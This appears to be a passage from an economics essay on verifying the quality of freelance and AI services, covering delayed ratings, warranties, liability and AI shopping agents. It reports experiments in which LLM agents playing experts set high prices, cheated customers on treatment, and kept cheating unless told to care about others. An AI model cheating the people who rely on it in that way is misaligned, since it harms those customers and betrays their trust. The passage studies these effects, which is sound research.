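A platform could leave payment unchanged and ask clients for a second rating once results are available. It would need to record each client's goal and starting point before the work began, such as "more orders from search, currently ten a month", then ask for the same figure on a date that suits the work, along with what else had changed. Fiverr's private survey closes too early for most SEO, and Upwork's score doesn't record why clients return or leave.

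Later ratings can reveal differences that early ones miss, as hindsight feedback did in the shopping-assistant experiments. But the researchers told participants whether the product met their requirement. A freelance client has to find out for herself, and by the time she is asked for a later rating, she may have forgotten the job or have no reason to reply.

The clients who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose a writer sells twenty blog posts to each of 100 clients, and the posts work for 40 of them. Half of those 40 reply because they still work with the writer, but only one in ten of the other 60 does. The platform receives 20 good ratings and 6 bad ones, so the writer appears to succeed 77% of the time instead of 40%. A small refund for replying, whatever the answer, would help. The platform could also show how many clients didn't reply.

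Even a client who replies may not know what caused the result. Her sales may have risen because a competitor closed, or fallen because Google changed its rankings. Suppose good posts raise a shop's sales by 5%, but sales also vary by about 20% for unrelated reasons. Averaging the results of 64 similar clients would reduce that variation to 2.5%, small enough for a 5% gain to stand out. But the freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study averaged fewer than 64 contracts in five years. A change by Google could also affect all 64 shops at once, so the platform would need to compare them with similar shops that hadn't bought posts.

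*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a provider can send each task to an expensive, reliable model or a cheap, less reliable one, and the client can't tell whether a failure came from bad luck or cost-cutting. If the expensive model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheap one 80%, the chance of exactly two failures in ten tasks is 19% with the first and 30% with the second, so a client who sees two failures learns very little about which model the provider used. After hundreds of tasks the difference would be clear, as long as the client can recognize each failure.

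### Reviewers, warranties and liability

An expert reviewer can find some problems before the client pays. Suppose 30% of $1,000 writing orders are worthless and a $100 review catches 60% of those. The review saves the client $180 on average, which is more than it costs. On a $200 order it would save only $36, which is less than it costs. The reviewer should not be hoping to sell the repairs, because, like a mechanic, they would then have a reason to find faults. Even a good reviewer can't be certain how customers will behave.

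A warranty makes the seller pay for failures. If a careful writer's $200 posts fail 10% of the time and a careless writer's fail 60% of the time, refunding failures in full costs the careful writer an average of $20 per post and the careless writer $120. The careful writer can offer the warranty more cheaply, so clients can treat the offer as some evidence of quality. But the writer needs protection from a client who never publishes the posts and still asks for a refund.

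*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a version for AI agents that combines escrow, collateral from the agent's provider and optional insurance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that vendors charge a liability premium that depends on how hard the work is to verify, and notes that ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026. Insurance suits definite losses, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account. It is harder to insure the shop owner against posts that attract nobody, because the insurer would have to show that better posts would have attracted people.

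### Experiments with human and AI experts

The laboratory evidence for liability now includes AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used the game from Dulleck and colleagues' 2011 experiment. Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert learns which.

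A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes both small and large problems. A customer gains 10 if the treatment works and pays the expert whether or not it does, but can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. If everyone is selfish and reasons perfectly, total income should be 12 without any rules, because experts always give the cheap treatment. It should be 24 if customers can verify the treatment or experts are liable for fixing the problem.

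In Erlei's experiments, liability made markets more efficient, but verifiability did not. When AI models played both sides without liability, no transactions succeeded. The AI experts set high prices and intended to cheat, and the AI customers stayed away. Human markets did much better because some experts were honest and customers were willing to trust them.

Erlei and Meub then let AI agents based on GPT-5.1 trade for 16 rounds. Most customers now entered the market, but mainly because prices fell, and experts not instructed to care about others kept cheating. Letting customers recognize experts from earlier rounds had small effects, often reducing undertreatment but increasing overtreatment.

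The AI customers looked at how low prices were and ignored what they implied about an expert's motives. Suppose customers can verify which treatment they received, and one expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. That expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. A rival who charges 3 and 6 earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so a selfish rival will always choose the cheap one. The customer gains 5 on average from the first expert (10 minus an average price of 5) but only 2 from the rival, because the cheap treatment works half the time and costs 3. An AI that picks the lower price list would leave her 3 worse off.

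These experiments probably overstate how well liability works in practice. Their rules force a liable expert to fix the problem, but a real client has to prove that the expert failed, which Erlei and Meub note is often impossible. A liable expert can still overcharge, too.

AI may offer an alternative, because an expert can write down the AI's goals and show them to customers. Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. The two most popular choices were to maximize everyone's total income and to maximize the expert's own. When customers could see the choice, they went to the experts who had chosen generous goals, and these markets did better than markets with only human experts. The gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. The AI in the experiment did follow its stated goal, but a company that advertises an honest AI adviser would need an outsider, perhaps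 a regulator, to confirm the claim.

### Letting an AI choose

An AI that inspects or buys on the client's behalf could read every competing offer, but how much it helps depends partly on how sellers and platforms respond. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shopping website that sells two of three products, with the third available elsewhere. Shoppers who compare two products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms. An AI *assistant* finds the two best products for each shopper and lets her choose between them, while an AI *agent* picks the best one itself.

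An example with invented prices shows how an accurate assistant can hurt a shopper. The website sells A and C, and the assistant adds B.

| | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with assistant | Gain with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $40 | $35 | $65 |
| B | $70 | Not shown | $18 | $52 |
| C | $40 | $12 | $10 | $30 |

Prices differ proportionally more than quality does, so the buyer gives quality only half its proper weight. Without AI, A seems to offer a gain of $50 − $40 = $10 and C a gain of $20 − $12 = $8. She buys A, and her actual gain is $60. With AI, the assistant correctly recommends A first and B second. A's price has fallen, so it now seems to offer a gain of $15, but B seems to offer $17. She buys B and gains $52, which is $8 less than she gained without AI, even though A was still available.

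Guo and colleagues find that shoppers as a group still gain from the assistant when the website sells A and C. An agent would also avoid this shopper's mistake by choosing A. But sellers know that an agent gives quality its full weight, so they may be able to charge more for it. Suppose the website already sells the two best products, with qualities of 1 and 0.9, and the third has a quality of 0.5. If shoppers had been keeping prices down by giving quality half its proper weight, the model's formulas imply that an agent nearly doubles the best product's price and leaves shoppers about 5% worse off overall. The model assumes that every shopper uses the agent and that production costs nothing, so the size of the effect is only illustrative.

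Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which AI models played both renters and sellers. Assistants saved their users $13.7 a day when sellers couldn't respond and $8.7 when they could. Sellers raised daily rates to recover some of the fees that assistants helped renters avoid, but renters without assistants didn't pay detectably more. When sellers required a phone call to cancel unwanted extras, the share of rentals on which assistants got them canceled in time fell from 97% to 13%.

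The buying agent may also have biases that others can exploit. In tests, AI shopping agents chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, later simulated a platform that ranks six products, sellers who write the descriptions and bid for a high position, and an AI agent that chooses for shoppers. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error what earned them most, without communicating.

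| Who learned | Change in shoppers' gains |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers alone did no harm because the platform still ranked products by quality, and the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions. Once the platform learned to sell the top positions, sellers of low-quality products could pay to have the agent see them first. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because businesses at different levels of the market profit from the same weakness without agreeing to. When the agent judged only quality and price, the extra harm from sellers and the platform learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. When shoppers overrode half of a biased agent's choices, they still lost 15.1%.

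The size of the losses depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulation uses a formula in place of a real AI agent, and the formula gives the product in first place a bonus of 1.30, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. Newer agents may be less biased toward first place. The simulated platform also earns money only from sellers' bids, and its shoppers can't leave, but a real platform that recommends bad products may lose customers. The client can reduce the risk by using an agent that earns nothing from the platform and by having it read the same offers in several orders.

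The table suggests how a client could use each arrangement.

| | Writing | SEO | Design | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based payment | Sales copy, paid by orders minus returns | Part of the fee held back until orders from search have lasted | Advertisements, paid by sales | Support requests, with audits of silent customers |
| Delayed ratings | Manuals, after customers have followed them | After six months and again after eighteen | Logos, after a test of what strangers remember | After the user has acted on the advice |
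| Review, warranty or liability | A subject expert checks facts before publication | A second consultant reviews the plan but can't sell the work | A refund if the design copies someone else's | Insurance for definite losses and a verified statement of the AI's goal |
| AI that inspects or buys | Compares a draft with competing pages | Checks new links and pages for breaches of Google's rules | Searches for similar images already in use | Compares advice from several providers, in varied order |
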